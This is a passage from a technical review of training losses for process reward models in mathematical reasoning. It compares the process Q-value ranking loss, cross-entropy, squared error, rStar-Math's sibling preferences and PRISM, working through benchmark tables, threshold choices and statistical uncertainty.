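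If the score is meant to express the correctness of the whole prefix, it should fall on average as steps are added, because each new step may contain an error. Li and Li nevertheless count such a fall against cross-entropy. In one of their examples, a cross-entropy scorer gives the three correct opening steps 0.916, 0.882 and 0.848, which they say contradicts the order in their theorem. These scores would be reasonable as estimates of the probability that no error has occurred so far. The cross-entropy scorer fails more seriously at the fourth step, where a sign error lowers the score only to 0.628. The process Q-value model's score falls from −0.07 at the third step to −5.4 at the fourth.

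Many useful steps also leave the chance of success unchanged. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from programming, where a step scorer guided a search for tests that expose bugs. When the training labels accepted steps that kept or raised the Monte Carlo estimate, 15.10% of the tests were successful, compared with 13.96% when the labels accepted only steps that raised it. The difference is small and the scorer was a classifier, but the result is consistent with the paper's explanation that the stricter rule excluded useful steps. The ranking loss does not reject such steps, but it trains the model to raise the score even though the probability of success does not rise.

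The scores that Li and Li print for individual solutions only partly follow the ranking. They usually drop sharply at an error, but in the sign-error example, all three correct steps score slightly below the reference of 0, and the third scores slightly below the second. In two other solutions, which correctly answer a problem about perfect cubes and an equation with a square root, the final step has the lowest score (−1.60 and −1.41), although by the theorem it should have the highest. One possible reason is that the margin lowers the score of any step the network is unsure about, and a final answer is often hard to verify. Because Li and Li use the minimum rule to compare solutions, the last step alone determined the score of each of these two. If the step scores had followed the theoretical order, the first step would have determined it instead.

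## Tests of the process Q-value loss by its authors and by others

Li and Li compared the process Q-value loss with cross-entropy and squared error, and two later papers repeated the comparison. Classifiers trained with the Q-value loss usually picked better solutions than those trained with cross-entropy. In one retest, however, squared error did about as well as the Q-value loss. The results on locating errors conflict.

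### The original comparison

All the scorers in the original tests start from DeepSeek-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with an added layer that outputs the logit. Li and Li trained most of them on Math-Shepherd, a set of 440,000 solutions with yes/no labels. They used each scorer with the minimum rule to pick one of up to 128 solutions per problem. Three models from 2023 and 2024 generated these solutions: MetaMath-Mistral-7B, MuggleMath-13B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The problems came from MATH500, a commonly used set of 500 test problems from MATH, and GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school math problems.

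The table shows best-of-128 accuracy in per cent. The first row is the accuracy of a single sampled solution.

| Scorer | MATH500, MetaMath | MATH500, MuggleMath | MATH500, Llama | GSM-Plus, MetaMath | GSM-Plus, MuggleMath | GSM-Plus, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 24.4 | 18.4 | 37.4 | 48.0 | 43.2 | 67.9 |
| Outcome reward model | 38.2 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 54.5 | 71.1 |
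| Squared error, yes/no labels | 38.4 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 71.0 |
| Squared error, tree-search labels | 27.0 | 26.8 | 41.4 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 70.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 42.0 | 37.0 | 39.8 | 61.7 | 62.2 | 70.8 |
| Ranking, margin 2 | 41.2 | 35.0 | 51.4 | 66.0 | 65.6 | 72.3 |
| Ranking, margin 4 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 47.8 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 |

With a margin of 4, the ranking loss beats cross-entropy in all six columns. The paper's headline gain of 11.6 points, from 39.8% to 51.4%, comes from the Llama column with a margin of 2. With that margin, the ranking loss does worse than cross-entropy on MATH500 for the other two generators.

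The cross-entropy scorer was weakest on Llama's MATH500 solutions with 128 candidates, where its accuracy was 39.8%, below the outcome reward model's. With 8 candidates, its accuracy was 43.6%, and the ranking loss with margin 2 led it by only 4.0 points.

One squared-error row uses yes/no labels, so it differs from the cross-entropy row only in the loss, a comparison the Qwen experiments did not include. Cross-entropy did better in five of the six columns, by 1.8 to 3.6 points. The other squared-error row uses continuous labels estimated by a tree search with Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, so the training solutions changed as well as the labels. Li and Li write that the search brought a marginal improvement over yes/no labels, but in their table best-of-128 accuracy is lower with the search in five of the six columns.

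They also used the scorers to guide a beam search, which repeatedly extends several partial solutions and keeps the eight with the highest scores. On MATH500, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 17.2% of the problems without search, 26.4% with the cross-entropy scorer and 31.6% with the ranking scorer. For Eurus-7b-sft, another open model, the figures were 19.4%, 24.2% and 29.2%. The ranking scorer's lead over the cross-entropy scorer was about five points for both models. Beam search involves scoring unfinished solutions, which is the task the Q-value theory describes.

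### How large the uncertainty is

An accuracy near 40% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Because all scorers choose from the same solutions, the standard error of the difference between two scorers depends on how often their results differ. If exactly one of the two is right on a fifth of the problems, it is 2.0 points. In that case, the leads of 2.6 and 2.0 points on MATH500 for the two smaller generators could easily be chance, but Llama's 8.0-point lead is unlikely to be. GSM-Plus has 2,400 problems and a standard error of about one point, so the leads of 3.5 and 3.4 points there are firmer evidence.

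These errors account only for the choice of problems. Training the same scorer again would also give a somewhat different result, and Li and Li report no repeated runs in the main table. Their ablations, in which they retrained the margin-2 and margin-4 scorers on the 390,000 solutions shorter than 512 tokens, give a rough idea of the variation. The retrained margin-2 scorer reached 43.8% on the MetaMath solutions and 37.4% on the MuggleMath solutions, compared with 41.2% and 35.0% in the main table. This small change in the data moved the result by about as much as switching from cross-entropy to the ranking loss improved it on these generators.

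Two choices by Li and Li may also have favoured the ranking loss. They report test-set results for two margins and mention no separate problems for choosing between them, while cross-entropy has no margin to tune. They also used only the minimum rule, although the Qwen team later found that the last-step rule worked better for classifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels.

As further evidence that the losses differ, Li and Li report that the two scorers ranked the steps in the same order in 29% of the test solutions. For no problem did the scorers rank all the candidate solutions identically, which is unsurprising with so many candidates. Two cross-entropy scorers trained with different random seeds would also rank the steps differently in many solutions, and Li and Li don't report this baseline.

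### What the margin and the wrong steps contribute

The ablations vary the margin and the treatment of wrong steps. Each cell shows best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500 for MetaMath, MuggleMath and Llama, in that order, after training on the 390,000 shorter solutions.

| Margin | Practical loss | Full loss, which also ranks wrong steps | First wrong step only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4 / 28.0 / 46.6 | 33.0 / 26.2 / 37.4 | 38.4 / 35.2 / 46.0 |
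| 2 | 43.8 / 37.4 / 50.4 | 38.0 / 32.0 / 48.6 | 38.4 / 35.2 / 46.0 |
| 4 | 44.6 / 37.4 / 48.2 | 40.2 / 34.8 / 46.0 | 40.8 / 38.6 / 49.8 |
| 8 | 44.6 / 38.8 / 46.0 | 35.6 / 32.6 / 37.4 | 41.0 / 37.6 / 50.8 |
| 16 | 39.2 / 35.0 / 39.0 | 38.0 / 32.6 / 44.2 | – |

Without a margin, the practical loss scores well below cross-entropy on the first two generators (36.4% against 42.0%, and 28.0% against 37.0%). The cross-entropy scorer had slightly more training data, but that is unlikely to explain gaps of 5.6 and 9.0 points. On these generators, the practical loss leads only with the margin, though on Llama's solutions it leads by 6.8 points even without one.

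It remains unclear whether the order among correct steps helps, because none of the variants keeps the margin and drops that order. Li and Li also did not train a cross-entropy scorer with a margin, for example by adding 4 to the logit of every wrong step during training. If that scorer did as well as one trained with the ranking loss, the gains would come from pushing wrong steps further down rather than from ranking.

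Ranking the wrong steps among themselves lowered accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons. Li and Li attribute the drop to the unchecked labels after the first error. But the printed formula reverses the order of the wrong steps, and if the code does too, accuracy might have dropped even with perfect labels.

With a margin of 8, using only the first wrong step left the average over the three generators at 43.1%, because a gain for Llama offset a loss for MetaMath. The later wrong steps therefore seem to add little information. For the version that uses only the first wrong step, Li and Li print the same values for margins 0 and 2 in all 15 cells. This is probably a copying error, so those rows can't be used to judge whether this version needs a margin.

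In the beam search with Eurus, margins of 4 and 8 gave 28.0% to 28.8%, and margins of 1 and 16 gave 24.8% to 26.6%. All of these are above the 24.2% for cross-entropy.

### Smaller training sets and other base models

Li and Li also trained both scorers on random parts of the data, with a margin of 4 for the ranking loss. The cells again show best-of-128 accuracy on MATH500 for MetaMath, MuggleMath and Llama.

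| Share of the data | Cross-entropy | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17.8 / 13.8 / 30.0 | 19.2 / 14.0 / 35.6 |
| 50% | 19.8 / 13.0 / 29.0 | 19.4 / 14.2 / 32.6 |
| 75% | 33.6 / 31.6 / 38.8 | 38.0 / 37.4 / 46.0 |
| 100% | 42.0 / 37.0 / 39.8 | 44.6 / 39.0 / 47.8 |

They conclude that the ranking loss needs fewer examples. But with a quarter or half of the data, its advantage is small or absent for two generators, and every score is below the accuracy of a single solution picked at random (24.4%, 18.4% and 37.4%). A scorer that does worse than a random pick has not learned the task, so these results are weak evidence of how many examples the loss needs.

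The runs may have been too short. One pass over 390,000 solutions takes about 190 updates at the batch size Li and Li give for their ablations, and they report that the loss flattens after about 200. A pass over half the data would end well before that. The 75% row is better evidence for their claim, because their loss leads cross-entropy there by 4.4, 5.8 and 7.2 points. The lead shrinks at 100% for the first two generators, so cross-entropy might catch up with more data.

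The base model mattered more than the loss. With the ranking loss and a margin of 4, Qwen2-Math-1.5B reached 33.2% on the MetaMath solutions, and its instruction-tuned version reached 47.6%. Li and Li tested six base models with the ranking loss but reported cross-entropy results for only one.

### Correct steps that score below 0.5

A scorer trained with a ranking loss can score correct steps below a threshold of 0.5, as happens in Li and Li's solution with the sign error. The ranking scores in the table are sigmoids of the logits.

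| Step | Cross-entropy | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.916 | 0.424 |
| 2 | 0.882 | 0.487 |
| 3 | 0.848 | 0.482 |
| 4 (sign error) | 0.628 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.584 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 0.489 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.399 | 0.001 |

The error is in step 4, where the ranking scorer's scores drop sharply. At a threshold of 0.5, however, both scorers report the wrong step: the ranking scorer reports step 1, and the cross-entropy scorer reports step 6. The ranking scorer would report step 4 at any threshold between 0.01 and 0.42, and the cross-entropy scorer would do so at any threshold between 0.63 and 0.84.

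Other solutions also have low scores. Li and Li print ranking scores for eight solutions, and the first step scores below 0.5 in seven of them. One cause is the margin, which lowers the scores of uncertain steps. With a margin of 4, the step in a single-step solution needs a 66% chance of being correct to score 0.5. In longer solutions, comparisons with later steps further lower the scores of early correct steps.

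A uniform shift in scores doesn't affect best-of-N selection, but it does affect ProcessBench results, and lowering the threshold only partly fixes this. The final steps of the two flawless solutions score 0.17 and 0.20 after the sigmoid. The false equation x² − 10x + 21 = 0 in another solution scores 0.22, so no single threshold can accept both final steps and still reject the equation.

Another way to find errors is to look for a sudden drop in score instead of a low score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), which tests scorers trained on outcomes, considers rules that compare each step's score with the previous one. Such a rule would not be enough to identify the error in the printed examples either, because the false equation lowers the logit by 1.16, while the correct final step of one flawless solution lowers it by 1.27.

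Papers also differ in how they set the threshold. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* chooses it on GSM8K, as the ProcessBench team did. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the process Q-value model as a baseline and picks the threshold with the highest F1 on the MATH problems, but it takes the yes/no predictions of its cross-entropy scorers as they are. Its comparison of the two kinds of scorer therefore depends partly on which one had a tuned threshold. The same paper combines step scores by the minimum for the process Q-value model and by the product for the classifiers, so its best-of-N results don't isolate the effect of the loss either.

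### A retest with three base models

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, propose a scorer that reads a solution both forwards and backwards. As baselines, they trained ordinary forward-reading scorers with cross-entropy, squared error or the process Q-value loss, which amounts to an independent retest. The training data again came from Math-Shepherd, without its one-step solutions, and the scorers chose among the same 128 solutions per problem as in the original tests. The margin was 4, and each solution's score was the minimum of its step scores.

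The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over best-of-8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. CE stands for cross-entropy and SE for squared error.

| Generator | Base model of the scorer | MATH500: CE | SE | Ranking | GSM-Plus: CE | SE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath | Rho-Math-1B | 18.5 | 22.3 | 23.4 | 36.6 | 40.1 | 42.1 |
| MetaMath | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.8 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 55.9 | 54.8 |
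| MetaMath | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 31.6 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 54.8 |
| MuggleMath | Rho-Math-1B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 33.7 | 38.8 | 41.8 |
| MuggleMath | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.9 | 31.8 | 31.0 | 53.4 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| MuggleMath | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 25.1 | 31.4 | 28.5 | 53.6 | 56.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama | Rho-Math-1B | 32.8 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 64.1 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Llama | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.4 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 68.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
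| Llama | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 40.2 | 42.5 | 40.6 | 68.9 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

The ranking loss beats cross-entropy in 17 of 18 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average, which supports Li and Li's main result. The lead grows with the number of candidates, from 1.8 points with 8 solutions to 4.0 with 128. More candidates give a scorer more chances to pick a wrong solution it happens to rate highly, and this seems to affect the cross-entropy scorers more.

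Squared error also beats cross-entropy, by 2.6 points on average, which is almost as much as the ranking loss does. The scorers built on Rho-Math-1B mostly do worse than a random pick, and without them squared error leads the ranking loss by half a point. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, squared error beats the ranking loss in five of six comparisons, although Li and Li, who used the same model family, had found squared error clearly worse than both other losses. If a pointwise loss can match the ranking loss, the ranking loss's lead over cross-entropy doesn't have to come from comparing steps with each other.

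The training set-up may explain the reversal. On the MetaMath solutions to MATH500, the DeepSeek scorers in the retest reached best-of-128 accuracies of 31.6% with cross-entropy and 31.8% with the ranking loss. Li and Li had reported 42.0% and 44.6% for the same solutions. The set-up thus lowered accuracy by more than ten points, several times the effect of the loss. Zhang, Gao and colleagues used a learning rate 15 times the one Li and Li give for their ablations, and updated the model after every 64 solutions instead of about 2,000. They used the same settings for all three losses, but those settings may suit one loss better than another.

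Each scorer in the table was also trained with only one random seed. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Zhang, Gao and colleagues separately averaged the scores of two models trained with different seeds. With cross-entropy, averaging raised accuracy on MATH500 to 34.6%, 30.4% and 43.6% for the three generators, within 0.6 to 1.6 points of the single ranking scorer. On GSM-Plus it lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 3.1 points. Changes of this size make any single cell weak evidence, although 17 wins out of 18 are stronger evidence.

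On ProcessBench, they tested only the Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scorers. The order of the losses is quite different there:

| Problems | Cross-entropy F1 | Squared error F1 | Ranking F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.8 | 50.7 | 43.0 |
| MATH | 37.7 | 21.1 | 28.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 13.3 | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.0 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Average | 28.7 | 21.3 | 23.8 |

Cross-entropy does best on the three harder sets. Zhang, Gao and colleagues merged and split steps to test the effect of unclear step boundaries, and the order of the losses stayed the same on every set. They do not state how they chose the thresholds. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would put the ranking scorer at a disadvantage, for the reason the printed solutions illustrate. A threshold chosen on GSM8K could also explain why cross-entropy does best on the harder sets, if the ranking and squared-error scores shift more as problems get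 harder.

### A retest with tuned thresholds

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, found the opposite on ProcessBench. Their paper is mainly about a way to label steps that takes less computation because it requires no sampled continuations. A language model computes how much a step raises the log-probability of the right answer, and subtracts the average rise for several wrong answers. To check that the labels work with different losses, they trained scorers with cross-entropy, squared error and a loss they call PQM, the usual abbreviation for the process Q-value model.

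They took 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions and labelled each one twice, once by their own method and once by Monte Carlo estimation with eight continuations. They built the scorers on Qwen3-4B-Base. Besides ProcessBench, they used PRMBench, which tests nine aspects of step quality, such as redundancy, consistency and resistance to misleading steps. The MATH500 column shows best-of-8 accuracy, with solutions ranked by their average step score.

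| Loss | Labels | ProcessBench F1 | PRMBench score | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Monte Carlo | 27.7 | 38.8 | 45.4% |
| Cross-entropy | Contrastive | 34.6 | 58.8 | 48.2% |
| Ranking | Monte Carlo | 37.9 | 45.4 | 44.0% |
| Ranking | Contrastive | 35.6 | 56.7 | 46.2% |
| Squared error | Monte Carlo | 31.0 | 43.1 | 45.4% |
| Squared error | Contrastive | 35.5 | 59.9 | 47.2% |

The ranking loss on Monte Carlo labels has the highest ProcessBench score, 10.2 points above cross-entropy on the same labels. Lee and colleagues suggest that it acts as a localised error detector, and note that the gain does not extend to broader measures of step quality. This holds in comparison with scorers trained on contrastive labels, which score at least 11 points higher on PRMBench with every loss. But among the three scorers trained on Monte Carlo labels, the one with the ranking loss also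 scores highest on PRMBench. It trails on MATH500 by only seven problems out of 500.

With contrastive labels, the three losses are within 1.0 point of each other on ProcessBench, and the ranking loss comes last on PRMBench and MATH500. Its advantage therefore depends on the labels. Changing the labels moved the PRMBench score by 11 to 20 points, compared with at most 6.6 for changing the loss.

Lee and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 separately on each dataset. This keeps a ranking scorer from being penalized for scores at an unusual level, but it also tunes every scorer's threshold on the test data. Such a threshold can't be chosen in practice, because nobody has marked the errors yet. The 37.9 is what the ranking scorer could achieve with an ideal threshold for each dataset, and it doesn't measure how well one threshold would work across problems of different difficulty.

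The different thresholds could explain why the ranking loss does worse than cross-entropy on ProcessBench in one retest and better in the other, but the base models and labels also differ. The area under the ROC curve would help separate these causes because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Lee and colleagues report it for their comparison of labels, but not for the three losses.

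## Comparing alternative next steps: rStar-Math and PRISM

Li and Li's loss compares steps at different depths of one solution, so its target ranking depends on an assumption about how the chance of success changes as the solution proceeds. Comparing sibling steps, which follow the same prefix, doesn't need that assumption. Two methods train on such comparisons: rStar-Math, Microsoft Research Asia's search system for maths problems, and PRISM, a procedure for retraining an existing step scorer.

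### What a shared prefix removes

The second step of the cosine solution reaches cos 208°. Suppose a model writes two alternatives for step 3. One uses cos θ = cos(360° − θ) to get cos 152°, which gives the right answer. The other uses the false identity to get cos(−28°). If the success probability is 0.95 after the first alternative and 0.25 after the second, the difference must come from the new step, because the problem, the earlier steps and the completer are the same. A comparison of step 3 with step 2 is harder to interpret, since q can rise simply because fewer steps remain.

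Comparing sibling steps also controls for the difficulty of the problem. On an olympiad problem, a sound step might have q = 0.10 and a flawed sibling q = 0.01. A threshold chosen on easy problems would reject both, but the sound step still ranks higher than its sibling. However, eight continuations from each step would often be too few to reveal the difference.

Even among siblings, a step can have a higher q without being more correct. If one sibling does the work of two steps, its q may be higher because it has made more progress and leaves fewer chances for a later mistake.

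### How rStar-Math selects its pairs

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer called a process preference model. Its training data come from Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial solutions and returns most often to the branches that have done well. A language model writes eight candidates for each step, each with Python code, and the search discards those whose code doesn't run. By default, the search completes 16 solutions per problem. A right final answer adds 1 to the total of every step on its path, and a wrong one subtracts 1. The Q-value of a step is its total divided by its number of visits, so a step with 12 successes and 4 failures has a Q-value of 0.5. (Li and Li's Q-value is a logit, so the two are on different scales.) From the third round of data generation onward, the previous round's scorer also supplies a starting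 value for each step.

For each prefix, rStar-Math takes the two candidate next steps with the highest Q-values as positives and the two with the lowest as negatives, and does not use the rest. The positive steps must lead to a right answer and the negative steps to a wrong one. The rationale is that Q-values are too imprecise to identify the best of several correct steps, but can reliably separate good steps from bad ones.

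Sixteen solutions per problem are weak evidence for that claim. Suppose all eight candidates for the first step have q = 0.5 and the search visits each one twice. About 80% of the time, at least one candidate succeeds twice and at least one fails twice, which produces the largest possible gap in observed success rate between equally good steps. Chance alone decides which step ranks higher in such a pair, so these pairs add noise but do not consistently favour one kind of step.

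The quality of the Q-values still matters a lot with this loss. With the same language model writing the steps, accuracy on MATH was 75.2% with the first-round scorer and 84.1% with the second-round scorer. Guan and colleagues blame the first scorer's weakness on unreliable Q-values, which came from only eight solutions per problem. The model that generated the training data also changed between the rounds, so the number of solutions may not explain the whole gain.

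Final steps follow a different rule, because identical reasoning rarely ends in two different answers. The positive examples are the two correct solutions with the highest average Q-values, and the negative examples are the two incorrect solutions with the lowest. Their prefixes can differ, so these pairs compare whole solutions to the same problem.

The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a certain winner, averaged over the four pairs that two positive and two negative steps form:

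L = −¼ × (sum over the four pairs of ln σ(r_positive − r_negative)).

The scores r come from a tanh function, which keeps them between −1 and 1. Two scores can therefore differ by at most 2, and the loss for a pair cannot fall below 0.13. Li and Li's loss, by contrast, allows training to spread the scores apart without limit.

### The ablation, and two models called PQM

Guan and colleagues compared their scorer with an outcome reward model and with a step scorer trained by squared error on the Q-values. They call the squared-error scorer "PQM", an abbreviation other papers use for Li and Li's process Q-value model. Li and Li's model is trained with a ranking loss rather than pointwise regression, so the rStar-Math result is not a test of Li and Li's method.

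The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Scorer | MATH | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | College Math | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 82.6 | 26.7 | 65.0 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 92.3 | 72.5 |
| Squared error on Q-values | 88.2 | 46.7 | 85.0 | 62.9 | 57.6 | 94.6 | 79.5 |
| Sibling preferences | 89.4 | 50.0 | 87.5 | 65.3 | 59.0 | 95.0 | 80.5 |

The outcome reward model only picked among finished solutions, while both step scorers guided a tree search. The large gap between it and the step scorers therefore reflects the effects of both step scores and search. The gap isn't evidence against pairwise losses, because the outcome reward model was also trained with one, on pairs of whole solutions.

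The two step scorers used the same kind of search, so they can be compared more directly. The one trained on sibling preferences does better on all seven benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.3 points and 1.7 on average. The largest lead, on AIME, is a single problem out of 30. On MATH the lead is six problems if the test set has the usual 500. Seven small leads in the same direction are more convincing than any one of them, but they all come from one pair of trained scorers.

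Guan and colleagues attribute the difference to the imprecision of Q-values, but at least two other factors could explain it. The training examples differed as well as the loss, since the regression model was trained on every step of selected solutions, while the preference model was trained on selected siblings. Squared error also has a weak gradient on confidently wrong scores, whether the output is a tanh or a sigmoid, so cross-entropy on the success shares would have been a stronger pointwise baseline.

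Sibling data also take a lot of compute to generate. Guan and colleagues searched 747,000 problems. With the 7-billion-parameter model, a round of data generation took three days on 60 A100 graphics processors, and the final round took a week. Pointwise training can use the same search trees, but it can also use solutions that never branch.

### How PRISM builds its pairs

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by reusing human labels. Its method, PRISM, starts from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a scorer released by the Qwen team. On PRMBench, this scorer marks 69.34% of the wrong steps as correct. The paper attributes such false positives partly to the training data, because most step labels in PRM800K are positive.

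PRM800K supplies about 26,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong next step after the same prefix. The other pairs come from temporal lookahead, which moves a later step of a solution to an earlier position in that solution and treats it as wrong there. For example, a correct solution to the cosine problem ends with "n = 152". This line becomes the negative example when it is placed directly after the problem, and the solution's actual first step becomes the positive one. Lookahead brings the total to about 220,000 pairs without new labelling.

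These negatives are wrong only because they skip the argument. A completer given "n = 152" straight after the problem will probably answer correctly, so its success probability is higher after the negative step than after the positive one. Lookahead pairs therefore train a scorer to rate steps by whether they are justified at that point, which makes the score a worse estimate of q.

PRISM then sorts the pairs by the gap between the scores of the correct and the wrong step. Training begins with gaps of 0.5 to 1 and moves in four stages to gaps of 0.1 to 0.2. If the scorer rates the wrong step higher, PRISM discards the pair as too hard to learn from, which is an odd choice for a method meant to correct overrated steps. The stages listed for the Qwen scorer also leave out pairs with a gap below 0.1. This leaves 12,000 of the 26,000 original pairs, and 132,000 after lookahead.

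The loss is −ln σ(p_correct − p_wrong). The scores p are already between 0 and 1, whereas the usual Bradley-Terry loss uses the logits.

### A correct step at 0.85 and a wrong one at 0.80

Agrawal and colleagues explain the advantage of pairwise training with an example in which a correct step scores 0.85 and its sibling scores 0.80. The sibling contains mostly the same valid reasoning but ends with a small arithmetic error. Cross-entropy pushes the logit of the correct step up by 0.15 and that of the wrong step down by 0.80. Features that both steps share, such as a correct set-up, receive both pushes, which add up to −0.65, so cross-entropy penalises valid reasoning because it appears next to an error.

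A Bradley-Terry loss on the logits instead pushes the correct step up and the wrong step down with equal strength, so the two pushes cancel on features the steps share. The logits are 1.73 and 1.39, a difference of about 0.35, so the gradient on each has magnitude σ(−0.35) = 0.41.

We can see the effect in a small model where each logit is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to one step. We make one update with a learning rate of 0.1.

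| | Correct step | Wrong step | Difference between logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.850 | 0.800 | 0.35 |
| After cross-entropy | 0.844 | 0.776 | 0.44 |
| After the pairwise loss | 0.855 | 0.793 | 0.43 |

Under cross-entropy, the correct step's score falls although its label is 1, which is the conflict Agrawal and colleagues describe. But cross-entropy widens the gap between the two scores slightly more than the pairwise loss does, and it lowers the wrong step's score further. If the aim is to get wrong steps below a fixed threshold, cross-entropy does better in this update.

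The downward push on shared features is also not a flaw in itself. For any such pair, it equals 1 − (p_correct + p_wrong), which is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The shared features occur once in a correct step and once in a wrong one, so on their own they justify a score of 0.5, and cross-entropy moves the scores towards that level. In a full training set, other correct steps with the same features push the level back up. The pairwise loss does not affect the level, which helps if only the order matters. However, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that cancelling shared features increases the variance of the estimates in some settings, so neither kind of loss is always better.

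PRISM's own loss cancels the pushes only approximately, because it uses scores between 0 and 1. The chain rule adds the factor p(1 − p), as with squared error, so the pushes on the example pair's logits become 0.062 up and 0.078 down. The loss is weakest on the most overrated steps. For a wrong step that scores 0.97 next to a correct one at 0.99, the downward push is only 0.014, compared with 0.97 under cross-entropy. The example pair's scores differ by 0.05, so going by the listed stages, the pair would not have been in the Qwen scorer's training data.

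### The loss and the new pairs

To test the loss alone, Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen scorer twice on identical steps. With cross-entropy, the false-positive rate on PRMBench fell from 69.34% to 67.26%. With the pairwise loss, it fell to 61.75%. They do not state how many pairs this test used, but a separate pairwise run on the 12,000 original pairs gave a similar 61.13%. Further runs varied the data and the curriculum:

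| Training after the Qwen scorer | Wrong steps approved | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.34% | 4.27% | 65.5 |
| Pairwise, 12,000 pairs | 61.13% | 7.10% | 67.0 |
| Pairwise with curriculum, 12,000 pairs | 60.58% | 7.20% | 67.3 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.00% | 6.00% | 65.6 |
| Pairwise with curriculum, 132,000 pairs (PRISM) | 47.13% | 12.69% | 68.0 |

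The pairwise loss accounts for about 5.5 points of the 22-point fall in false positives. Most of the rest appears only when the pairwise loss and the lookahead pairs are used together. Adding the lookahead pairs lowered the rate by 13.5 points with the pairwise loss and the curriculum, but cross-entropy had almost the same rate on the larger set as in the test of the loss alone. The curriculum made little difference on the small set. Nobody ran the pairwise loss without the curriculum on the large set, so the curriculum's share of the final result is unknown.

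The number of rejected correct steps tripled at the same time. Raising the threshold on the original scorer would also accept fewer wrong steps and reject more correct ones, and a pairwise loss can shift the level of the scores without improving their order. Agrawal and colleagues address this by plotting both error rates over a range of thresholds, where PRISM has the better trade-off, but they do not report such a curve for the loss alone. Their proof that pairwise training lowers false positives at equal recall doesn't show that the loss improves the order either, because it assumes that training moves all correct steps up and all wrong steps down by the same amount.

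By the end of the curriculum's last stage, the PRMBench average for simplicity, which covers redundant steps and circular reasoning, had risen from 52.1 to 59.7. The average for soundness, which covers errors of fact and consistency, was 71.0 before and after. One would expect this pattern from lookahead pairs, because they teach a scorer when a step is out of place.

PRISM did not improve average F1 on ProcessBench, which was about 72 after the third stage, compared with 73 for the original scorer. On OlympiadBench, the share of errors located rose from 54.6% to 58.5%, but the share of error-free solutions accepted fell from 85.5% to 72.6%.

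### False positives in best-of-N and search

Agrawal and colleagues accept more rejected correct steps because they consider false positives worse. Their argument uses a scorer that only approves or rejects whole solutions, with best-of-N picking at random among the approved ones. Let p be the share of correct solutions, α the share of wrong solutions that the scorer approves and β the share of correct ones that it rejects. As N grows, the accuracy approaches

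p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α].

If β = 0, p = 0.5 and α = 0.47, the limit is 68%, no matter how many solutions one samples. If α = 0 instead, the limit is 100% for any β below 1, so rejecting correct solutions only increases the number of samples needed.

This asymmetry holds only for a scorer without false positives. With α = 0.47, raising β from 0 to 0.127 lowers the limit from 68% to 65%, so false negatives also do harm. The model also leaves out the graded scores that real scorers give. With graded scores, best-of-N depends on which solution scores highest, and a false positive matters little if a correct solution scores higher.

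In the search experiments, PRISM beat the original Qwen scorer in every setting shown, with reported gains of up to 33% for best-of-N and up to 22% for guided beam search. The tests used Qwen and Llama models as generators on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench (a set of programming tasks) and 100 problems from MATH500. Maximum gains on sets this small are likely to overstate the typical effect, since an accuracy near 50% on 100 problems has a standard error of five points.

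These results cannot be credited to the loss, because the comparison between the full method and the scorer it started from also includes the effects of the lookahead pairs, the curriculum and the additional training. The final answer also came from a weighted vote, in which each solution adds its score to the total for its answer, so the outcome depends on the level of the scores as well as their order. For example, if a scorer gives 0.5 to each of two solutions with the same wrong answer and 0.9 to one with the right answer, the wrong answer wins by 1.0 to 0.9, even though the right solution ranks first.

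Results from reinforcement learning were mixed. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PRISM as the reward scored 42.5% on GSM8K and 15.8% on MATH500, compared with 31.2% and 14.2% when trained with the original scorer. On OlympiadBench, it scored lower with PRISM, at 4.0% compared with 5.0%.

### How sibling training can support best-of-N

Adding a constant to the scores of all steps that follow the same prefix does not change the sibling loss, and the constant can differ between prefixes. Suppose two siblings after a sound prefix have logits of 3 and 1, and two after a flawed prefix have logits of 4 and 2. The loss would be the same if the second pair had logits of 1 and −1. But with logits of 4 and 2, the better continuation of the flawed prefix has the highest score of all four steps.

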